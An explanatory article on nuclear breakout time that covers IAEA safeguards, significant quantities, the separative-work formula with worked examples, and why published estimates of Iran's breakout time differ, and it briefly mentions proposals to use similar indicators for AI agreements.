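# Nuclear breakout time as a warning indicator, and its proposed use for AI

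## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. Governments and independent analysts estimate it from the state's stock of nuclear material and the capacity of its plants. The best-known estimates concern Iran, whose 2015 agreement with six world powers set limits meant to keep its breakout time at a year or more for about a decade. Writers on AI governance have since suggested similar measures for agreements that would limit AI.

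### Fissile material and enrichment

A nuclear explosion comes from fission, in which neutrons split atomic nuclei. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. This happens easily in only a few isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass). Nuclear weapons use highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which contain these isotopes. A state has to produce these materials in specialised plants because neither can be mined.

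Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238 (U-238). Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that fissions easily. Enrichment raises that share. In the most common method, operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, which spin at high speed to separate the slightly heavier U-238 from the U-235. This produces one stream richer in U-235 than the feed and a poorer one, called tails. A single centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before.

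Fuel for nuclear power plants usually contains 3 to 5 percent U-235. Uranium is called low-enriched below 20 percent and highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and "weapon-grade" normally means about 90 percent or more. The 90 percent line is a convention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, an introduction for students, notes that a weapon could use any highly enriched uranium, but that a weapon made with more enriched uranium needs less of it and can have a smaller, lighter warhead.

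The same equipment can enrich uranium to 5 percent for reactor fuel or to 90 percent for weapons, depending on how operators run it, as a former US nuclear security official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* A country that builds an enrichment plant for reactor fuel therefore also has the main equipment for making weapon material. Its stock of reactor fuel gives it a head start, because enriching natural uranium to a few percent takes more time and effort than enriching it from there to 90 percent.

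To make a weapon from plutonium instead, a state needs a reactor, where plutonium forms as the uranium fuel burns, and a plant to separate it chemically from the used fuel. Estimates for Iran leave out plutonium because Iran had no separation plant, and the reactor that might have supplied the plutonium was unfinished when the 2015 agreement required a change in its design.

### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

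Because the same plant can serve both purposes, the law relies on commitments and inspections to separate them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member agrees not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are inspections and monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it, and the IAEA checks that the declaration is correct and complete.

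The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three objectives for inspections in states under comprehensive safeguards agreements: to detect the diversion of declared material, the undeclared production or processing of material at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the country. The first two cover a state that seizes its own declared stock and runs its declared plants at full capacity to make weapon material. Analysts call this a dash, or breakout in the strict sense. The third covers production in secret facilities, or sneak-out, which is much harder to detect. In the glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and emphasizes deterrence through the risk of early detection.

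The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows much of the work that separates a fuel programme from a bomb. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Levite and Dalton (2026) note that the treaty does not define "manufacture" or "acquire", and that neither it nor the safeguards prohibit a state from producing and storing highly enriched uranium. A member may also withdraw on national security grounds with ninety days' notice and keep the plants and material it built up as a member. According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators understood this, and knew that some governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an extreme case. The IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and associated activities, and no international body has a standing mandate to monitor the design of warheads or missiles.

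A government worried about a neighbour's enrichment plant may find no violation. It can still estimate how long the neighbour would need to turn the plant to military use, usually by calculating the breakout time.

### Two meanings of "breakout time"

Strictly defined, breakout time covers only the production of the nuclear material for a weapon. It excludes weaponization, which is the design, manufacture and assembly of the weapon itself. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's deputy director-general for safeguards, calls this the commonly accepted meaning in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from March 2015. The time to a weapon is longer because it includes weaponization, but newspapers and politicians often call this longer period "breakout time" too.

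Two figures for Iran show how much depends on what is being measured. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* put the time Iran needed to produce weapon-grade uranium for a first device at "probably less than one week". A year later, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, Israel National News' *US report* gave Iran's "breakout time" as nine months to a year. A reader comparing the two would conclude that the period had grown about fortyfold or more.

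Most of that growth comes from the change in what was being estimated. The later figure was the time to a weapon, as Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* makes clear in reporting the same intelligence. Before the strikes of June 2025, the American agencies had put that time at around three to six months, so the comparable estimate rose from that range to between nine and twelve months. Breakout time itself must also have lengthened, since the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the nine-to-twelve-month figure does not show by how much.

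Confusing the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb with the time needed to build the bomb does harm in both directions. Anyone who reads a breakout time of one week as a week to a bomb overstates the urgency, a mistake the Arms Control Association criticizes at length in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The opposite mistake, which gets less attention, is to read a nine-month estimate for a bomb as the time needed to produce the material. Someone who does this may think inspectors have most of a year to detect production, when enrichment could take only a small part of that period and the remaining work is easier to hide.

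Greg Thielmann, also writing for the Arms Control Association, tried to clarify the term by distinguishing the narrow sense of "breakout" from "effective breakout", which covers more of the path to a weapon. The IAEA uses another measure, conversion time. According to the definition quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this is the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a device, excluding transport beforehand and assembly afterwards. A figure in days or months therefore means little unless its author specifies the start and end points.

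### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Breakout time describes what a state can do with its plants. A second group of terms describes the state's overall position, which depends on its intentions as well as its equipment. Levite and Dalton complain that writers use these terms interchangeably, and offer definitions with rough timescales.

Nuclear latency is the build-up of capabilities useful for weapons as a by-product of a peaceful programme, or of a military one with another purpose, without any plan to create a weapons option. Levite and Dalton place a latent state more than two years from a weapon. Under nuclear hedging, a state deliberately develops the capabilities but holds back for now, and it is more than six months from a weapon. A threshold state has not built a nuclear device but has everything it would need to complete its first about three to six months after its leaders decided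 to. Once a state has made the material cores and the other components, it has arguably passed the threshold, in Levite and Dalton's view, even if the parts are kept in separate buildings, and it is then weeks, days or hours from a weapon.

A state can have a breakout time of a week and still be months from a weapon, as American estimates for Iran in 2025 held. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless argued that enriching uranium to 60 percent made Iran "in essence" a threshold state, a judgment based on material alone. Levite and Dalton list five attributes of threshold status: fissile material, weaponization, delivery vehicles, a military organisation to handle the weapons, and a political strategy for using the position. A state may be well advanced in some of these and behind in others.

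The timescales also don't always agree with the definitions. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. That timescale puts it near the threshold, but they find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, and without such a plan the case looks more like latency. Two states with identical plants could therefore belong in different categories, and outsiders would have to infer the difference from what they know of each government's purposes.

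Of the five attributes, analysts default to fissile material because it is a bottleneck for every weapons programme, is easier for outsiders to observe than the others, and is easy to quantify. Levite and Dalton accept these reasons but warn that this simplification can produce very misleading assessments.

### An indicator without a track record

Breakout time is a mechanism-based indicator, a warning measure that people trust because they understand the causal steps behind it rather than because it has predicted past events. In the same way, an engineer who knows how much a reservoir holds and how fast water is coming in can work out when it will overflow, even if it never has. People trust other warning measures because of their record. A bank relies on credit scores because borrowers with low scores have defaulted more often, and it doesn't need to know why.

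Past nuclear programmes offer little evidence for testing estimates of breakout time, which assume declared plants running at full capacity. Levite and Dalton count some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, most of which stopped short or turned back. Those that pressed on seldom did so openly, and a secret programme does not test such an estimate. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) observes that almost every state that sought nuclear weapons in the previous three decades did so secretly, and names North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania. The US government long judged that Iran, too, was more likely to use covert facilities than declared ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

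A state may also choose not to dash for a weapon even when it could. According to Crisis Group, Iran's breakout time had been below six months for about four years by early 2015, and Iran had not built a weapon. This is good evidence against the idea that a short breakout time leads a state to dash. But it can't show whether the six-month figure was correct, because the estimate is only of how long the work would take if Iran began it.

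Governments that fear a dash also act before it can happen. Negotiators agreed on limits for Iran's enrichment plants in 2015. In June 2025, a month after the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time at less than a week, American and Israeli aircraft bombed the plants. Whatever part the estimate played in that decision, nobody can now observe whether Iran would have made the dash or how long it would have taken.

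Analysts can still test some of the steps. The Arms Control Association cites a *New York Times* report that the United States keeps a cascade of Iran's first-generation centrifuges to check its assumptions about their performance. This helps test one number in the calculation, but the others need separate evidence.

### The links in the estimate

The calculation, and the warning that governments hope to draw from it, depend on six links.

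1. Quantity of material. Analysts must assume how much one weapon requires. They usually take the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium.
2. Enrichment work. The effort needed to reach that quantity depends on the starting material. A stock at 60 percent needs far less further work than natural uranium.
3. Plant performance. The number, type and reliability of the centrifuges, and the time operators need to rearrange them, turn an amount of work into an amount of time. The result is breakout time.
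4. Weaponization. The state has to make a device from the material. It can do part of this while enrichment is still under way, so the time to a weapon may be shorter than the two periods added together.
5. Detection and response. Other governments must notice the dash, agree on what they have seen, and act. What remains of breakout time after the delay before detection is the warning time, and it has to exceed the time a response takes.
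6. Political decision. Leaders have to order the dash, and every period above starts from that order.

The first three links can be estimated from physics and from plants that inspectors can visit, although experts using the same data still disagree about how efficient the machines are and how long it takes to reconfigure them. There is less evidence for the later links. Weaponization leaves fewer visible traces, a response depends on governments that may disagree about what to do, and the decision to build a weapon may not have been made yet. The Defense Intelligence Agency addressed both ends of this chain in its 2025 assessment, which judged that Iran probably needed less than a week to make the uranium for a first device and that its senior leaders had probably not decided to restart the weapons programme they had halted in 2003.

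## How much uranium and how much enrichment work one weapon needs

A breakout estimate starts from an assumed amount of uranium for one weapon, usually the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235. A formula from the 1940s then gives the enrichment work needed to produce that amount from a given stock. Analysts seldom dispute the formula, but they put different assumptions into it, and some of these affect the result far more than others.

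### The significant quantity

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure includes an allowance for losses in conversion and manufacturing. The IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235 for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kg for uranium below 20 percent, which a state would have to enrich further. Inspectors use these numbers to plan their work. At each facility, they want to be able to conclude that the operator has not diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period.

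An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the number in 1977, after several years of work. The IAEA document that sets out safeguards for NPT members had made it the objective to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in good time, but left the term undefined. The group called its values provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. Thomas Cochran, a physicist and long-standing critic of the number, gives this history in his 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. In *Significant Quantities Rant* (2012), Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies write that they know the experts allowed for processing losses but have seen no further discussion of what kind of device the experts had in mind.

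Cochran and his colleague Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. In August 1994 the NRDC called on the IAEA to cut its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to one-eighth of their existing values. It considered those values outdated and technically wrong. It also considered them dangerous, because kilograms of stolen Russian nuclear material had recently turned up for sale on the black market.

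Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues largely accept the critics' case. They write that states can and do build weapons with much less material than the significant quantity, even after losses. They would still keep the significant quantity as a reference point because governments have agreed on it and it doesn't depend on guesses about the skill of a particular state's designers.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the significant quantity determines how often inspectors must visit, since a state must not be able to divert that amount between inspections. If the IAEA lowered its plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg, the value that the US Department of Energy uses, it would need about twice as many inspections. The agency is chronically short of money, so whether to change the figure is a political question for its members. Moore also rejects two common descriptions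 of the significant quantity, as the approximate amount needed for a bomb and as the minimum amount.

These replies defend 25 kg as a planning figure for inspectors but do not dispute the critics' physics. Breakout estimates, however, use 25 kg as the amount a weapon actually requires. If the critics are right, those estimates overstate the breakout time for any state with competent designers.

### Which kilograms

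Analysts who use the figure "25 kilograms" may mean different amounts. The IAEA's figure is for the U-235 alone. At 90 percent enrichment, 25 kg of U-235 is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium (25 divided by 0.9), so Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute gives about 27 kg. Others mean 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which at 90 percent contains 22.5 kg of U-235. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assume 20 kg of uranium at 90 percent, of which 16 kg would remain after processing losses.

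The differences become serious when the uranium is well below weapon-grade. In 2012 the head of Israeli military intelligence claimed that 100 kg of uranium at 20 percent would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. Dividing 100 by 25 gives four, but as Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues point out, the stock would have held only 20 kg of U-235, less than one significant quantity. They found a similar mistake in a White House blog post, which equated 400 kg of highly enriched uranium removed from various countries with 16 bombs. Assuming an average enrichment of 36 percent, that material contained about 144 kg of U-235, or fewer than six significant quantities.

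The chemical form also matters, because only 67.6 percent of the mass of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, is uranium. *Where Is Israel's Red Line for Iran?* (2012), an anonymous post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, applies this to Iran's stockpile. Iran then had 91.4 kg of hexafluoride in storage, enriched to "up to 20%". It contained 61.8 kg of uranium and, at a measured enrichment of 19.2 percent, 11.9 kg of U-235. With the material that Iran had begun turning into reactor fuel, and after allowing for losses, the total was about 20 kg.

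Israeli officials reportedly feared that Iran would have a bomb's worth of this material within months. Iran's stock was still below the IAEA's figure of 25 kg, but the contributor preferred Cochran and Paine's lower figures and concluded from the same stock that Iran was "already there".

### The formula for enrichment work

Enrichment divides a mass of feed, F, into a mass of enriched product, P, and a mass of tails, W. Let f, p and w be the fractions of U-235 in each. If the plant loses no material, the total uranium and the total U-235 both stay the same:

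F = P + W

fF = pP + wW

Solving these for the feed and the tails gives:

F = P(p − w) / (f − w)

W = P(p − f) / (f − w)

The operators choose w, the share of U-235 left in the tails. A lower w saves uranium but takes more enrichment work. According to the physicist John Holdren in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), commercial plants usually leave 0.2 to 0.4 percent, and closer to 0.4 percent when uranium is cheap compared with enrichment.

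These equations cover only the amount of uranium. To measure the effort of enriching it, Paul Dirac introduced a second quantity in an unpublished 1941 paper, which Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls took up the following year. *SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) recounts this history. Each kilogram of uranium gets a "value", V(x), that depends only on x, its fraction of U-235. The aim is to choose V so that the total value rises by the same amount whenever a centrifuge does the same amount of sorting, however enriched the uranium inside it is.

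Suppose a centrifuge splits one kilogram at concentration x into two equal halves, at x + d and x − d. The value gained is

½V(x + d) + ½V(x − d) − V(x) ≈ ½d²V″(x)

where V″ is the second derivative of V and d is small. How large d is depends on the mixture. A centrifuge multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by roughly the same factor at any concentration, and it follows that d is proportional to x(1 − x). When nearly all the atoms are of one kind, a pass through the machine changes the percentage very little. For the gain in value to be equal at every concentration, V″ has to cancel the square of that factor:

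V″(x) = 1 / [x²(1 − x)²]

Integrating twice gives the value function, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Fuchs and Peierls derived the same condition from the entropy of a mixture, using a step that Bernstein admits he cannot explain. Bernstein also complains that most accounts drop the constants of integration without mention. These constants would add a term ax + b to V, but they can safely be dropped because the two balance equations make that term cancel out of every total.

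The separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

If the masses are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU), which engineers also use to rate centrifuges. This result is a minimum because a real plant does some extra work, for example when it mixes streams of different enrichment and has to separate them again.

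### Starting from natural uranium and from 60 percent

Suppose a state wants 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent, starts from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Each kilogram of product needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The work per kilogram is therefore

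1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

where carrying more decimals gives 192.9. For 27.8 kg the total is about 5,360 SWU, and the state needs some 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium. That feed contains about 43 kg of U-235, of which 25 kg ends up in the product and 18 kg in the tails.

Published figures agree with this after adjusting for the amount of uranium each assumes. Heinonen gives about 5,000 SWU for 27 kg, and Lincy and Milhollin use about 4,000 SWU for 20 kg.

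Now suppose that the state already has uranium at 60 percent and is content to leave 20 percent in the tails. The value function is 0.081 for the feed and 0.832 for the tails. Each kilogram of product needs 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 kg of feed and leaves 0.75 kg of tails, so the work per kilogram is

1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081) ≈ 2.24 SWU

Producing 27.8 kg of weapon-grade uranium this way takes about 49 kg of feed and 62 SWU, roughly 1/86 of the enrichment work needed when starting from natural uranium.

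Part of the saving in enrichment work comes from leaving more U-235 in the tails, which *Another Dirac* (2010) notes can be worthwhile when feed is plentiful. If the state used 0.3 percent tails here too, it would need only 42 kg of feed, 7 kg less than with 20 percent tails, but the work would double to 126 SWU. The 20 percent tails also remain useful for later enrichment.

But most of the saving comes from enrichment work the state has already done. The table shows the material for one significant quantity at each stage from natural uranium to 90 percent enrichment, assuming 0.3 percent tails throughout.

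| Enrichment reached | Uranium still to process (kg) | Work done so far (SWU) | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,100 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 530 | 3,820 | 71% |
| 20% | 130 | 4,850 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 5,230 | 98% |
| 90% | 28 | 5,360 | 100% |

Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 5 percent removes more material than any later step, though it looks like a small change on a percentage scale. The plant has to remove more than nine-tenths of the original uranium, nearly all of it U-238, which leaves the centrifuges far less to process afterward. By 60 percent only 42 kg is left, and removing another 14 kg brings it to 90 percent. Holdren gets almost the same shares for a product at 93 percent, with 71 percent of the work done by the time the uranium reaches 5 percent and 97 percent by the time it reaches 60 percent.

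### Which assumptions matter most

For a given feed and tails, the work is proportional to the amount of product. Starting from natural uranium, a state that needs 25 kg at 90 percent has to do about 4,820 SWU instead of 5,360, and one that needs 20 kg about 3,860. The NRDC's eightfold cut would reduce the 5,360 SWU to 670. The dispute over the significant quantity could therefore matter a good deal, but the amounts analysts commonly use, between 20 and 28 kg, change the work by less than a third.

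The choice of tails can affect the enrichment work more than the assumed size of the weapon does. Lincy and Milhollin calculate 96 SWU per weapon from Iran's 60 percent stock, about one and a half times the 62 SWU above, although they assume a smaller weapon. Their figure is higher because they leave only 1 percent uranium-235 in the tails and treat the feed as 54 percent enriched, since the IAEA describes it as enriched "up to" 60 percent. In return, they need 33.6 kg of feed per weapon instead of 49 kg.

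The starting material matters far more than either choice. According to the IAEA estimates that Lincy and Milhollin use, Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium at up to 60 percent and 5,508.8 kg at up to 5 percent in May 2025. The 5 percent stock contained more U-235, about 275 kg against 245 kg. But making one significant quantity at 90 percent from it would take about 1,540 SWU with 0.3 percent tails, roughly 25 times the work needed from the 60 percent stock. Getting the weapon's size wrong by a quarter would cause a much smaller error than overlooking the more enriched stock.

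Thirty kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains 18 kg of U-235, which is less than a significant quantity. A state with only that much would have to make up the rest from less enriched uranium, which takes much more enrichment work. Once it has about 49 kg at 60 percent, further stock does little to speed up the first weapon, but it lets the state make a second and third nearly as quickly.

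All of this assumes that the state wants weapon-grade uranium. Holdren notes, as do Lincy and Milhollin, that Iran could use its 60 percent uranium without enriching it further, though the weapon would be heavier or less powerful. No enrichment work would then remain, so an estimate of the time to reach 90 percent would give no warning of such a weapon.

### The count of ten weapons

The best-known number from these calculations is a count of weapons. The IAEA put Iran's stock at up to 60 percent at 440.9 kg, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that this could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to. He added that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* (2026). The figure matches the number of significant quantities in the stock:

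440.9 × 0.6 / 25 = 10.6

That is a measure of contained U-235. It assumes that the whole stock is enriched to 60 percent and that Iran loses no U-235 to the tails. With tails at 20 percent, as in the earlier example, each weapon would take 49 kg of feed, and the stock would be enough for nine weapons.

Holdren instead assumes 20 to 25 kg of uranium at 93 percent enrichment per weapon, which gives 11 to 14 weapons from Iran's stock. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues prefer to measure the stock at its present enrichment. They use an IAEA rule of thumb called the effective kilogram, which is the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. By that rule, the stock is 159 effective kilograms, or six significant quantities.

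| Assumption for each weapon | Weapons from 440.9 kg at 60 percent |
|---|---|
| 25 effective kilograms, the rule that Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues prefer | 6 |
| 25 kg of U-235, with 20 percent tails | 9 |
| 25 kg of U-235, with no loss to tails | 10 |
| 20 to 25 kg at 93 percent (Holdren) | 11 to 14 |
| 33.6 kg of feed (Lincy and Milhollin) | 13 |
| One-eighth of a significant quantity, as the NRDC proposed | 84 |

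Estimates for one stock of uranium range from six to 84 weapons, which is a good reason not to treat any of them as a forecast. They don't account for whether Iran has working centrifuges, whether it can make the rest of the weapon, or whether its leaders want ten weapons or any. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reports that, according to the IAEA, the uranium would be sufficient for about ten weapons "if further enriched". That condition is easily lost, as when Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, described the same stock as "equivalent to more than 10 nuclear devices" in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*.

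The 440.9 kg figure is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025, as the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites were beginning. In September 2026 the agency still could not establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The formula can't determine how much of the material Iran can recover, and the enrichment work required depends on that amount. Iran needs about 62 SWU for a first significant quantity if it can recover 49 kg, but about 5,360 SWU if it can recover none and has to start again from natural uranium.

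## From enrichment work to a number of days

To turn enrichment work into time, analysts divide it by what the plant can do in a year:

time in years = SWU needed / (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Shortly before the 2015 agreement took effect, Iran was running about 9,000 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1. If each did 0.8 SWU a year, their combined capacity was 7,200 SWU a year. Producing a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 5,360 SWU when starting from natural uranium, or about nine months at that capacity. Producing the same quantity from uranium already enriched to 60 percent takes about 62 SWU, or three days.

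Both figures depend on simplified assumptions, so neither is a forecast. Nine months is the time Iran would need if it started from natural uranium, left tonnes of low-enriched uranium in storage, and added no machines during those months, although it had thousands more IR-1s installed and idle. The three-day figure combines the 2015 plant with a stock that Iran began to build up only in 2021, and it includes only enrichment time. Operators would first have to rearrange the cascades and bring them into steady operation, which could easily take longer than three days.

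Dividing the enrichment work by a plant's capacity becomes less informative as capacity grows. By Lincy and Milhollin's figures for May 2025, Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow could together do about 130 SWU a day, and enriching enough of the 60 percent stock for one weapon would take 96 SWU, or about 18 hours. Lincy and Milhollin wrote instead that Iran might enrich enough for five weapons within about a week, and that the actual time would probably be longer. When so little enrichment remains, the delays that the formula omits make up most of the total time.

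### What a centrifuge achieves

A centrifuge does less work in a production cascade than in theory or when tested alone. The table compares nominal outputs with two sets of estimates of working output, in SWU a year. One set comes from *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021), by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group led by the physicist David Albright. The nominal figure for the IR-6 is Iran's own claim.

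| Centrifuge | Nominal or claimed | Lincy and Milhollin | The Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | – | 0.8 | 0.5–1.0 |
| IR-2m | 5 | 4 | 3.67 |
| IR-4 | 5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| IR-6 | 10 | 6.6 | about 5.25 |

Iran's claimed figure for the IR-6 gives a breakout time about half as long as the Institute's figure does. Lincy and Milhollin calculated their figure from Iran's operations at Fordow in 2022, when two cascades of IR-6s supplied a set of IR-1s with uranium enriched to 5 percent. To supply enough, each IR-6 had to perform at least 6.6 SWU a year.

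Estimates of output have changed even for the IR-1, the centrifuge with the longest record. *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), put it at about 0.5 SWU a year when little was known about the Fordow plant. At that rate, the nine months above become fourteen. *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, from the Wisconsin Project, which also produced Lincy and Milhollin's timetable, later derived a figure of 0.79 from production at Natanz.

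Such a figure is the plant's output divided by the number of machines inspectors counted. The Wisconsin Project gives two reasons for caution. Iran might have run more machines when the inspectors were away, in which case the figure would overstate each machine's output. It might also have chosen to run the machines below capacity.

### Getting the plant and the uranium ready

A plant set up to make reactor fuel needs changes before it can make weapon-grade uranium efficiently. According to the Arms Control Association, estimates differ in their assumptions about how quickly Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges, how many would break in the process, how fast it could install more, and how much extra uranium it would need to cover losses. New cascades also have to run for a while before operators can withdraw any product.

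Breakout time also depends on which uranium the state can use. In March 2021 Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute demonstrated a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin that does the enrichment calculation for an ideal cascade, in which no work is lost to mixing streams of different enrichment. In his example, a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, starting with uranium at 19.75 percent, could produce twelve significant quantities a year, which gives a breakout time of one month.

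For late February 2021, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) gave a capacity of 8,258 SWU a year and a breakout time "as short as 3.1 months". That is three times as long as in Henderson's example, even though the plant was larger. His example would use up about 130 kg of 19.75 percent uranium for each significant quantity, and Iran had resumed making uranium at that level only in January. The Institute worked from the stock Iran had, most of it below 5 percent. Henderson said his calculation assumed perfect performance, but his assumption about the uranium stock probably affects the result more.

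### The Institute's calculator

The Institute's estimates are among the most detailed published. Its first estimates used computer simulations of Iranian cascades, which its staff and centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia developed over several years and published in 2013. *New Estimates of Iran's Breakout Capabilities at Declared Sites* (Albright and Burkhard, 2019) replaced these with a simpler calculator, which starts from the ideal-cascade formula and then lengthens the result to match the simulations of real cascades. The Institute sets the target at 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, slightly less than the IAEA's 25 kg of U-235.

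The calculator's adjustments lengthen the estimate substantially. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, apply the calculator to a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, each doing 3.6 SWU a year, and a supply of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. They get 3.1 months, while plain division, with the amount of feed they assume, gives about 1.4. The older simulations, scaled to the same output per centrifuge, give 3.8 months. The calculator and the simulations, both from the same group, therefore differ by about a fifth on the same case. They aren't independent, because the simulations supplied the calculator's adjustments.

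Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran's breakout time as of late February 2020 was 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. They took the capacity of the Natanz and Fordow plants from the IAEA's latest report and left out the advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant, which they thought would complicate a breakout without speeding it up. They assumed that during a breakout Iran would reinstall older machines from storage, adding two cascades of IR-1s a month and 1,000 IR-2ms over three months. They also excluded uranium enriched to less than 2 percent, about a quarter of the stock, because Iran would have had to modify its cascades to use it.

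The range comes mainly from one gap in the data. The IAEA had reported most of the remaining uranium only as enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent. Iran had 1,113 kg of it, measured as hexafluoride. If the average was 4.5 percent, one weapon would require 900 kg, less than Iran had. If it was 3.5 percent, one weapon would require 1,250 kg, and Iran would have to make up the difference from natural uranium, which adds a step. The estimated breakout time was 3.1 months in the first case and 4.6 months in the second.

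The two ends of the range also differ in whether they include set-up time, when nothing is enriched. The 4.6-month figure includes about two-thirds of a month for set-up, and the 3.1-month figure includes none. Including set-up time would raise the lower figure to about 3.5 months. The published 3.8 months is the average of the two cases, so it is not necessarily the most probable value. The range also doesn't account for other uncertainties, such as whether Iran would use the stored IR-2ms at all.

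### Why estimates for the same date differ

The widest gap between published estimates dates from the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement. A study on the Iranian website nuclearenergy.ir claimed that Iran would need at least 18 months to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, while US Secretary of State John Kerry put the time at about two months. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, started with the website's numbers and changed its assumptions one at a time.

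| Assumptions | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|
| Iranian study: 9,000 IR-1s, natural uranium, 10,000 SWU needed | 12–18 |
| The same, with 6,000 SWU needed | 6.7–10.5 |
| Starting from 3.5 percent uranium | 2.2–3.5 |
| Using all 18,000 installed IR-1s | 1.1–1.8 |
| Adding some weeks to change over the cascades | 2–3 |

The first change removes a double count. The Iranian authors had already allowed for inefficiency in each centrifuge's output, then allowed for it again by raising the work needed from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU. Together, the first three changes cut the estimate to about a tenth. None of them involves a dispute about how well an IR-1 performs, because Albright and Stricker accepted the website's range for that.

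The change of starting material is hard to dispute, since Iran had far more low-enriched uranium than one weapon required. Counting 9,000 machines that were installed but not enriching is more debatable. The Iranian study assumed the changeover would take at least six months, whereas Albright and Stricker assumed weeks. They cite remarks by Iranian officials but decline to give details because the subject is sensitive, so readers cannot fully check this correction.

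When the agreement took effect in January 2016, the dispute concerned 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in storage. The Institute's calculator gives a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, close to the American government's figure of twelve, and seven to eight months if it also reinstalled the stored IR-2ms. According to Albright and Burkhard, officials of the US Department of Energy told one of them privately that the American figure left out the IR-2ms. Heinonen had already noticed a discrepancy in March 2015, when he estimated seven to nine months under the expected terms in a fact sheet for the Washington Institute and asked what parameters the American government had used.

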